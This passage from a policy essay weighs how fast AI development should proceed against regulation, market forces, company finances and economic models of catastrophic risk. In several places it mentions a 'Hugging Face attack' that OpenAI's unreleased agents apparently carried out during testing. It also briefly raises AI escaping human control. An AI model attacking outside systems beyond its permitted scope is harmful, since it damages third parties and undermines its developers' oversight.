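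The European response took longer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

The table compares these responses with the AI Act. The last two columns show how much a quantity would grow over the same time if it doubled every 7 months or every 4 months.

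| Response | Time taken | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 48 times | 860 times |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| EU ban on sexual image tools, from the Grok investigation to taking effect | About 11 months | 3 times | 6.7 times |
| Digital Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times |
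| White House accord, from the end of the attack to signature | 11 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The faster responses were also narrower or weaker. The ban covers a single practice, and the Omnibus mainly postponed duties that legislators had already agreed on. Improvised measures may also be badly designed. An article in Lawfare argues that government review of new models is unlikely to make AI reliably safer if the standards are unknown and the legal authority is contested. Passing such a review might depend as much on a company's relations with the government as on its safety work.

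### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-moving technology and slow-moving law the "pacing problem". Amodei thinks AI makes it unusually severe. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he argues, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He accepts that governments are often right to move slowly, since they have great power and shouldn't use it hastily. But he worries that even recent measures are at least a year behind the technology.

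The size of this gap depends on which view of AI progress is right. Amodei expects his "country of geniuses" to arrive if current trends continue for another year or two. If it were 20 years away, Congress would have time to pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one. His argument is therefore mostly a consequence of the fast view and not separate evidence for it.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, shares AI companies' complaint about slow institutions. After the Hugging Face attack, he said the European Commission's working methods didn't suit such rapid developments, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. But slow methods can have a purpose. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), which a language model drafted and the initiative's director edited,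 points out that consulting the public and affected groups takes time and openness. Companies racing in secret offer little of either, so governments may have to choose between consulting properly and acting in time.

A faster legislature would still face a second problem, which is knowing what laws to write. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980. When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

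Amodei says Anthropic faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024. The company thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it couldn't tell what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which were meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Amodei now thinks that evidence exists, and wants independent experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block unsafe ones.

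Slow diffusion makes Collingridge's dilemma less severe for ordinary uses of AI. If hospitals take ten years to adopt a system, regulators can study the first few hospitals and change the rules before the rest depend on it. This doesn't work when a single early failure could do irreversible damage.

### Do rules only need to keep up with deployment?

People who expect a gradual transition can answer that rules have to keep up with deployment, where Narayanan and Kapoor think harm arises, and not with progress in the laboratories.

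This answer is fairly convincing for the high-risk duties that the EU postponed. They cover uses such as recruitment, lending and education, where an AI can do little harm until an organisation adopts it. But adoption can be fast. The share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, while the EU's duties for these uses are 16 months late.

Acting too early or too drastically also has drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites nuclear weapons. Stopping their spread has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These measures were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to get.

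The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against relying on deployment rules alone, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act against OpenAI, according to a New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises. The Lawfare article on government review similarly warns that some of the most serious risks might come from models that companies use only internally.

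### Adaptation buffers

Most people can't use a dangerous capability as soon as it appears in the most advanced AI systems. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner points out that the best model at any time is expensive to train, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls rapidly. Often within a couple of years, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. A government might keep track of the few companies at the frontier. But to prevent everyone else from reaching a given level of ability indefinitely, it would have to watch more and more people ever more closely.

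A simple calculation shows what determines the length of the buffer. Suppose that reproducing a dangerous capability costs $C_0$ when it first appears, that attackers can afford it once the cost falls to $C_1$, and that the cost falls by a factor of $f$ each year. The buffer in years is then

$$B = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln f}$$

Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, according to Bernardi and colleagues, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. That implies the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, the cost of a capability would take six years to fall from $100 million to $100,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, it would take three years, which is less time than the EU took to write the AI Act.

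The formula assumes that attackers have to pay for the capability themselves. A theft, a leak or an open release could end the buffer almost immediately. In 2023, Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and someone leaked it online a week later.

Toner suggests two ways to get more time. Companies can keep new frontier models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts earlier. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that companies release models in stages.

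Much of the preparation doesn't need a new law. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into making harmful use harder, stopping it from succeeding, and limiting the damage if it succeeds. For example, criminals can use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can prepare by hiding its staff's contact details, training them to recognise such emails, and letting very few of them open the most sensitive files. Software companies can also use frontier models to find and fix security holes before weaker models that can exploit them become widely available. For biological threats, Toner's examples include stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

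Toner doesn't claim this will always work. She thinks the outlook would be poor if several new threats appeared within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI that escapes human control. That limit matters in cases like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's own unreleased agents carried out. The attacker was already at the frontier, so there was no buffer.

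### Could AI speed up institutions too?

AI could do some of the work that makes institutions slow. It can already read long documents and help draft new ones, and in some fields it might replace slow tests. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests or parts of clinical trials. Otherwise they might keep demanding the old tests for years after better methods exist.

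But AI also creates more work for institutions. Amodei expects it to produce so many new drug candidates that they overload the approval system. Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications a year and can review 100. If AI doubles the number of applications but lets the regulator review only 50% more, 50 applications are left over each year. After three years, the backlog is 150, and a new applicant waits an extra year even though the regulator works faster.

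AI can shorten lawmaking only by the time spent on the tasks it speeds up, as Amdahl's law implies. If analysis and drafting had taken up a third of the 39 months before the AI Act entered into force, and AI had done them instantly, the process would still have taken 26 months, most of them spent on bargaining between governments and members of parliament. The Omnibus took only eight months, partly because it amended an existing law, but also because legislators had a deadline. It entered into force six days before most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started.

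Better analysis also can't settle conflicts of interest. The Commission had not decided by late September whether to tighten its rules, because doing so might hurt Europe's economy if other countries didn't follow. AI might help more with enforcement, since a small AI Office could use it to check the documents that companies send. However, the best models would often come from the companies under investigation, so the office would need an independent way to check the models' output.

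## What happens when the market sets the pace?

AI companies have to pay for computing power long before they know how much it will earn them. Investors provide the money because they expect future revenue. The companies spend it on chips and electricity, which let them train better models and serve more customers, and the resulting revenue helps them raise more money. Under market-paced development, the speed of progress depends largely on how quickly this cycle repeats.

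A simple model shows when the cycle can pay for itself. Suppose a company puts all its revenue back into computing power, and each dollar of computing power brings in $e$ dollars of revenue in the next round. Investors add $k$ dollars for each dollar of revenue. Each round then multiplies revenue by

$$e(1+k)$$

Without outside money, revenue grows only if $e$ is above 1. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents per dollar of computing costs in the last quarter of 2025. At that ratio, investors would have had to add almost half the company's revenue just to keep revenue level. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning just over two dollars per dollar of computing costs, so in this model its revenue could have doubled each round without new investment.

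The model is too generous because it leaves out wages and all other costs, and assumes customers would buy twice as much at the same price. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but its growth slowed and its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The third-quarter figures are unaudited.

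### What speeds the cycle up?

Rivalry can make companies spend more than any of them would like. Suppose two companies each make $50 billion a year, and a better model costs $10 billion to train. If only one company trains it, that company takes $20 billion of business from its rival. The table shows what the first company makes, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival doesn't train | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
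| Company doesn't train | 50 | 30 |
| Company trains | 60 | 40 |

In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are caught in a prisoner's dilemma and are spending enormous sums on ever smaller improvements. Each company makes more money by training, whatever its rival does, but if both train, each makes $40 billion instead of the $50 billion it would make if neither did.

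In the example, training loses money if less than $10 billion of business would move, so how hard companies race depends on how much customers care about having the best model. MacCarthy and Klaus think most don't care much, because existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools.

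There is also some evidence that customers care which models are best. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models had lost ground to OpenAI's, and expected growth to recover after the release of Opus 5.5. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. On thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The warning about falling behind is consistent with how AI companies spend their money, although companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly for legal protection.

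The dilemma also assumes that a better model only moves customers from one company to another. If a better model makes AI useful for tasks that no model could do before, both companies can gain from training one, and they would keep racing even if neither feared losing customers to the other.

### What slows it down?

Customers can slow the cycle by refusing to pay. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* described companies realizing how large their AI bills were. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Customers also care about reliability. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, the bank Goldman Sachs has stopped non-engineers from using advanced AI tools, citing risk as well as cost and productivity.

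Chip supply is a different kind of limit, because more money can't immediately buy chips that factories lack the capacity to make. Most of the capacity for making the world's most advanced chips is in Taiwan, and Anthropic says that efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage. Anthropic also competes for computing power with much richer companies, some of which own data centres and design their own chips. When supply is fixed, more investment mostly raises the price of chips and changes who gets them.

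Power is also scarce. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for small data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest sites, which need over a thousand megawatts, face delays. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that, according to the Financial Times, Anthropic had also agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, although Reuters couldn't confirm this.

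Finally, investors may lose confidence that the revenue will arrive. This can happen years before customers stop buying, because investors are paying for future growth rather than today's sales.

### One speed for building, another for using

The market sets different speeds for building frontier models and using them. Investors fund building based on what they believe AI will earn over many years, but a firm's decision to use a model depends on whether the firm can save money with it now, after paying to change its procedures and check the results.

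Companies can therefore build AI infrastructure much faster than customers put it to use. In October 2026, the research firm Gartner estimated that through 2030 the industry would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The gap doesn't prove that the spending is wasteful, since a data centre that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. But much of the money goes to chips, which soon become outdated, so the owners can't wait decades for customers to reorganise their work.

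AI adoption can also speed up while development slows. MacCarthy and Klaus report that companies are moving some work from expensive frontier models to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If this continues, AI could spread faster because it is cheaper, but frontier companies would have less revenue to spend on training.

Sales to businesses have grown quickly so far. In September 2025, Anthropic had 950 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, and about a year later it had 11,900. But the small productivity gains in Britain suggest that most customers haven't yet changed how they work. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, says it is unclear how fast businesses will adopt AI. In WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), he notes that radios went from about 10% to 90% of American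 homes within a decade, while washing machines took several decades.

### Does the money come from research or from ordinary work?

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research. They estimate that research and development has directly accounted for only a small part of past productivity growth. They also think that a researcher's whole job takes many skills, including handling equipment and working with other people, and that by the time AI had them all, it could do a large share of other jobs too. They later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

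If those who expect a gradual transition are right, commercial deployment is the main driver of the transition. Companies would earn most of their money from accountants' offices, call centres and warehouses, which would pay for the next generation of models. The transition would be easy to notice, because AI would be doing a great deal of ordinary work before growth became explosive.

However, the most valuable use of AI may not be the one that speeds up its progress most. A company could earn 95% of its revenue from customer service and still make its fastest progress by using AI in its own laboratory. AI might also automate software research before medical or industrial research, because software research is mostly digital. Erdil and Barnett argue more convincingly about where the money will come from than about whether a software feedback loop could start before most of that money arrives.

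### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023, Paul Christiano suggested a way to tell which view is right before growth becomes explosive. On the slow view, general AI systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI is powerful enough to double world output in a year. On the fast view, they will be earning less at that point, possibly far less.

At the time, Christiano guessed that such systems earned about $1 billion a year. The figures for 2026 are far higher. In September, Axios reported, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. Reuters had reported over $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, also from an unnamed source. Anthropic has since disclosed a run rate of about $71 billion for 30 September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The two companies'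 combined total was therefore about $135 billion using the July figure for Anthropic and $151 billion using the latest one.

All these figures are unaudited. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so when a company is growing quickly, it is much higher than revenue over the past year. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, half its run rate. The total also leaves out Google and every other AI company.

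If revenue grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time it takes to go from $R_0$ to $R_1$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(R_1/R_0)}{\ln g}$$

| Growth per year | $135 billion to $10 trillion | $151 billion to $10 trillion | $151 billion to $30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 4.7 times | 2.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.9 years | 3.8 years | 4.8 years |

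The middle row is roughly Anthropic's recent pace. Its revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters, and its run rate grew by 14% in October. Either pace, if it continued for a year, would multiply revenue by nearly five. But second-quarter revenue was about 2.4 times first-quarter revenue. Growth that slows this much within a few months is a poor basis for a forecast of several years, and $10 trillion would be close to a tenth of the world's current output.

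Christiano also estimated how much evidence the growth so far provides. He supposed that someone with the fast view considers every tenfold step between $10 million and $10 trillion equally likely to be the one where explosive growth begins. At $1 billion, two of the six steps have passed without explosive growth. This rules out a third of the starting points that the fast view allowed, and shifts the odds towards the slow view by a factor of 1.5.

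At $151 billion, about 4.2 of the six steps have passed and the factor is 3.3. Someone who started with a one-in-three probability of a fast takeoff, as Christiano did in 2018, would now be at about 13%. Christiano was willing to raise the upper limit to $100 trillion to be more generous to the fast view, and the probability would then be 17%.

Many people with the fast view would reject the calculation. They may think that explosive growth needs a different kind of AI, and that today's models will become about as important as the internet and then level off, so it isn't fair to infer a revenue prediction for today's models from their belief in a fast takeoff. Christiano replied that if today's kind of AI transforms the world first, the takeoff will be slow anyway. Anyone who still expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect revenue to level off, and he asked why it would do so between $1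 trillion and $10 trillion rather than earlier.

The reply is good, but the test so far has been fairly easy for the slow view. People with either view could have expected AI to be worth $150 billion a year, which is little more than a thousandth of world output. Only the slow view predicts that revenue will grow at least another 66-fold before an explosion.

That may depend on timing. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is mid-2028. By then, the two companies would be earning a little under $1 trillion a year at threefold annual growth, or about $7 trillion at tenfold growth. If an intelligence explosion followed within months, the slow view would clearly fail the test at threefold growth and only narrowly fail it at tenfold growth.

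### Shares fall in autumn 2026

Investors' confidence weakened in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development. Two days later, AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described investors weighing what a slowdown might cost them, after a year in which share prices had risen mainly because of optimism about AI.

In October, investors worried more about debt and returns. Shares around the world fell sharply as investors began to doubt that the trillions going into data centres and chips would pay off quickly enough, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 17% soon after Gartner published its estimate.

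On 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Several of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. Shares rose the next day, but on 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%, their largest daily falls since April 2025, as NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* reports. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD lost 9% and 17%. American shares lost roughly $3 trillion, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

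People disagree about why tech stocks fell. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* reported concerns that the new Congress could slow the construction of data centres, and President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus call this a rewriting of history, because AI shares had been falling for weeks before the election as investors realised that revenue might never match the spending. NDTV adds that some investors were taking profits after the previous day's rally.

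The election probably contributed to the selling. On 4 November, the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13%, even as the wider market was rising. But some of the largest technology companies rose that day, and a general fear of AI regulation should have hurt them too. They fell only on 5 November, after heavy selling in Asia overnight. The most likely explanation is that the election gave investors a new reason to sell shares they already thought were too expensive.

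### The votes against data centres

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November and backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). (Tom's Hardware counts 45, a few of which had no results at the time.) Ohio had 21 of them. Several towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centres. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

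Tom's Hardware reports that by then more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. A company that can't build in one town can often build in another. It is also unclear whether the new measures affect projects already under way.

State laws could have a much larger effect. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause. They think a slowdown might help AI companies by stopping them from building data centres that nobody needs and by weakening the race to train larger models. But scarce computing power could also make the race worse if each company tried to secure the remaining supply before its rivals.

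### Did the market slow training, or only its financing?

Nothing public shows that the market slowed frontier training in autumn 2026, and Anthropic could still raise money from investors. In its IPO, it priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Private sales of shares to business partners brought the total to more than $107 billion. The shares closed their first day, 19 November, 17% above the offer price while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

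Investors seem to have become more selective. Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, said it had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure but asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's new shares. Financing may therefore have become more expensive for companies that build data centres while remaining plentiful for a leading AI company. This would still affect training eventually, because Anthropic rents most of its computing power from companies that have to finance the buildings and chips.

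The effect would take years to show, because AI companies sign contracts for computing power long in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $452 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its main computing contracts by value, about $441 billion.

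Once signed, such contracts weaken market discipline. If Anthropic has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, cancelling a training run saves little money. A fall in expected revenue might even encourage the company to train more, in the hope of winning back customers with a better model. It could instead use the chips to serve existing customers, but only if enough of them wanted the extra capacity.

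Anthropic also has enough cash to ignore investors for a while. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its November share sales brought in about $105 billion more. The total is more than three times the $70.7 billion in commitments due by September 2027, not counting revenue or other costs.

On 9 November, four days after the fall in share prices, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. This is weak evidence that training continued as before, because the company must have done most of the work earlier. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September are more informative, because they came before the November fall and followed safety incidents, not a shortage of money. OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing after the Hugging Face attack, so a safety failure delayed financing.

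At Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to ensure its systems are safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Ordinary shareholders can't easily force him to change course. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise the next $100 billion. Its computing commitments alone will soon exceed its current revenue run rate, so it will probably need to raise more unless revenue grows well beyond that rate.

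## Is the pace the market sets the right one?

Pressure from investors would matter less if the pace that investors and customers reward were also the best pace for everyone else. Economists usually presume that a market works reasonably well unless there is a specific reason for it to fail, and they disagree about whether there is such a reason in the case of AI.

### The case for leaving it to the market

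Nobody knows enough to choose the right speed for a whole economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them act on it without anyone having to collect it. A hospital knows which of its tasks a model could do safely, and a bank knows which mistakes it can tolerate. Officials know much less about either. Goldman Sachs, for example, restricted its staff's use of AI without a regulator requiring it.

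Delay can also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. The harm from slower economic growth is less visible, but it adds up. Incomes double in 35 years at 2% growth a year and in under 18 years at 4%.

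Companies have their own reasons to be careful. An accident can drive customers away, lead to damages in court or delay a stock-market listing, as it did for OpenAI. The threat of liability can change what companies do even before anyone sues. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended. The threat may have stopped useful implants as well as dangerous ones.

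Governments make mistakes too. The public tends to blame an agency for approving something harmful but rarely notices when the agency delays something beneficial. Officials who controlled the speed of AI could favour friendly companies, and established companies could lobby for rules that new rivals can't afford to follow. A fair comparison therefore weighs the market against the regulators a country actually has, not ideal ones.

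These arguments are most convincing for ordinary uses of AI, where the customer knows the job and suffers from the mistakes. They are less convincing for frontier development, because a customer such as a hospital cannot know whether an unreleased model is about to break into someone else's computers.

### Who pays for the harm?

A developer gets much of the profit from going faster but bears only part of the harm it may cause. Economists call the harm to everyone else an externality. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Courts can't take more than the company has, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion, and it releases the model even though society's expected loss is $100 billion. If the disaster killed everyone, no one could hold the company liable.

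Markets also rely on trial and error. A company that sells a bad product loses money, and its competitors learn from the mistake. Trial and error doesn't work if the first mistake is permanent. For example, nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Rivalry makes both problems worse, and can even lead companies to take risks that are against their own interests. Suppose two companies can each develop AI quickly or slowly. If they go at the same speed, each earns $50 billion. If only one goes fast, it earns $80 billion and its rival $20 billion. Each company that goes fast adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $200 billion. The table shows a company's earnings minus its expected loss from a disaster, in billions of dollars.

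| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 50 | 0 |
| Company goes fast | 60 | 10 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both companies race and make $10 billion instead of $50 billion. If the disaster also cost the rest of the world $2 trillion, the race would cost the public another $400 billion on average.

Whether a company goes fast depends on how much it would lose in a disaster. Going fast brings in an extra $30 billion of business and adds $20 billion to the company's expected losses. If a disaster cost each company more than $300 billion, both would go slowly without any regulation. Courts could have the same effect by making a company pay more than $100 billion for a disaster it caused, which is only a twentieth of the damage to the public. But the courts would have to identify the company responsible, the company would need to have the money,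 and its managers would have to believe the risk estimate. Managers who thought that racing added five percentage points to the risk of disaster, instead of ten, would race unless the company stood to lose more than $600 billion.

The companies might also avoid a race if each could see how fast the other was going and respond quickly, because neither could then expect to earn $60 billion for long. A big lead may also help. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student's draft paper, finds that a team far enough ahead may be able to invest as much in safety as society would want and still win.

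### When should adoption wait?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) compares the market's pace with the best one. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. The damage would be greater if the technology had become more capable by then.

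Waiting is useful because every year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. If $\mu$ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, and such a disaster would arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, then

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the technology will cause a disaster, and assume that such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the least can go wrong and add the others as confidence grows.

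In their numerical example, half the sectors can't switch back, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because, at their discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent loss that grows at rate $g$ is worth $1/(0.04-g)$ times its current annual size, which is 71 times at 2.6% and 500 times at 3.8%. The technology's benefits also last for a very long time, so a few years' delay loses little of their value, while an irreversible disaster could do damage forever. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

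In this model, companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage it does. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy, so its sector could adopt the technology first when it ought to wait.

In principle, a tax equal to the expected harm that companies ignore would fix this. For example, a disaster might do damage worth three times a sector's output, with companies bearing losses worth 1.7 times output. The model's formula then gives an initial tax of about 45% of output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and more than 300% if it improves by 3.8%. No regulator could measure growth well enough to set the tax accurately. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Some version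 of this rule always does better than an unregulated market in their model, although regulators would have to know which sectors are dangerous.

The case for waiting assumes that society learns about the danger equally quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans shows that if people learn from use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The argument is stronger when people can undo the adoption. It seems right for a legal research tool that invents cases, since lawyers will find the mistakes and can stop using it, but it is a poor argument for risking a failure that nobody could reverse.

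Acemoglu and Lensman's model also can't represent an intelligence explosion, because its mathematics requires growth to stay below the discount rate. The model covers the adoption of a technology, but some of the worst risks may come from developing it.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries some chance of killing everyone. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. The 10% gain therefore justifies a 1% risk of extinction, which is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, but not a 2% risk, which is equivalent to losing 12%. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

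As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so at some point they should stop using the AI. The stopping point depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If consumption is $c$ times today's level, a year of life is worth $6 + \ln c$ years of consumption when $\gamma = 1$, and $7c - 1$ when $\gamma = 2$. With a 1% annual risk, people should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

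For $\gamma = 1$, people stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. For $\gamma = 2$, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance.

Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking. Jones assumes that without AI, growth is 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years.

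| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a person's life. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk, because the gain is then of the same kind as the loss, years of life. The case for speed therefore depends much more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

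The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree and would accept less risk. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends the model to include this possibility, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing is best in some cases.

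Jones's results also imply that people with different incomes and attitudes to risk should want different speeds. Poor people gain more from growth, so they should be more willing to accept risk than rich people. But everyone faces the same risk of extinction, and in a market, a few companies and their investors decide how large it is.

### Could going faster be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute the assumption that standing still is safe. The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases, so every year at the present level of technology carries some risk. If the annual risk $\delta(A)$ depends only on the level of technology $A$, and technology advances at speed $\dot{A}$, the total risk adds up to

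$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

Getting through a dangerous period twice as fast roughly halves the total risk, if the annual risk stays the same. For example, an annual risk of 0.5% adds up to an 18% chance of catastrophe over 40 years, but only 9.5% over 20. If progress stopped for good in the middle of the period, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Richer societies can also afford to give up more consumption for safety, so the annual risk could rise at first and later fall. In that case, faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

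This reasoning applies to the risk of living with existing technologies, but much of the worry about AI concerns creating something new. If the world has to get through ten dangerous inventions, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 18% whether they come quickly or slowly. But if rushing raises the risk of each to 4%, the total is 34%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can have either effect on this kind of risk.

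They also assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. An AI boom could easily resemble this example, because customers pay for more capable models and few pay for pandemic detection. The model is therefore a better argument for speeding up vaccines and safety research than for letting the market set the pace of AI.

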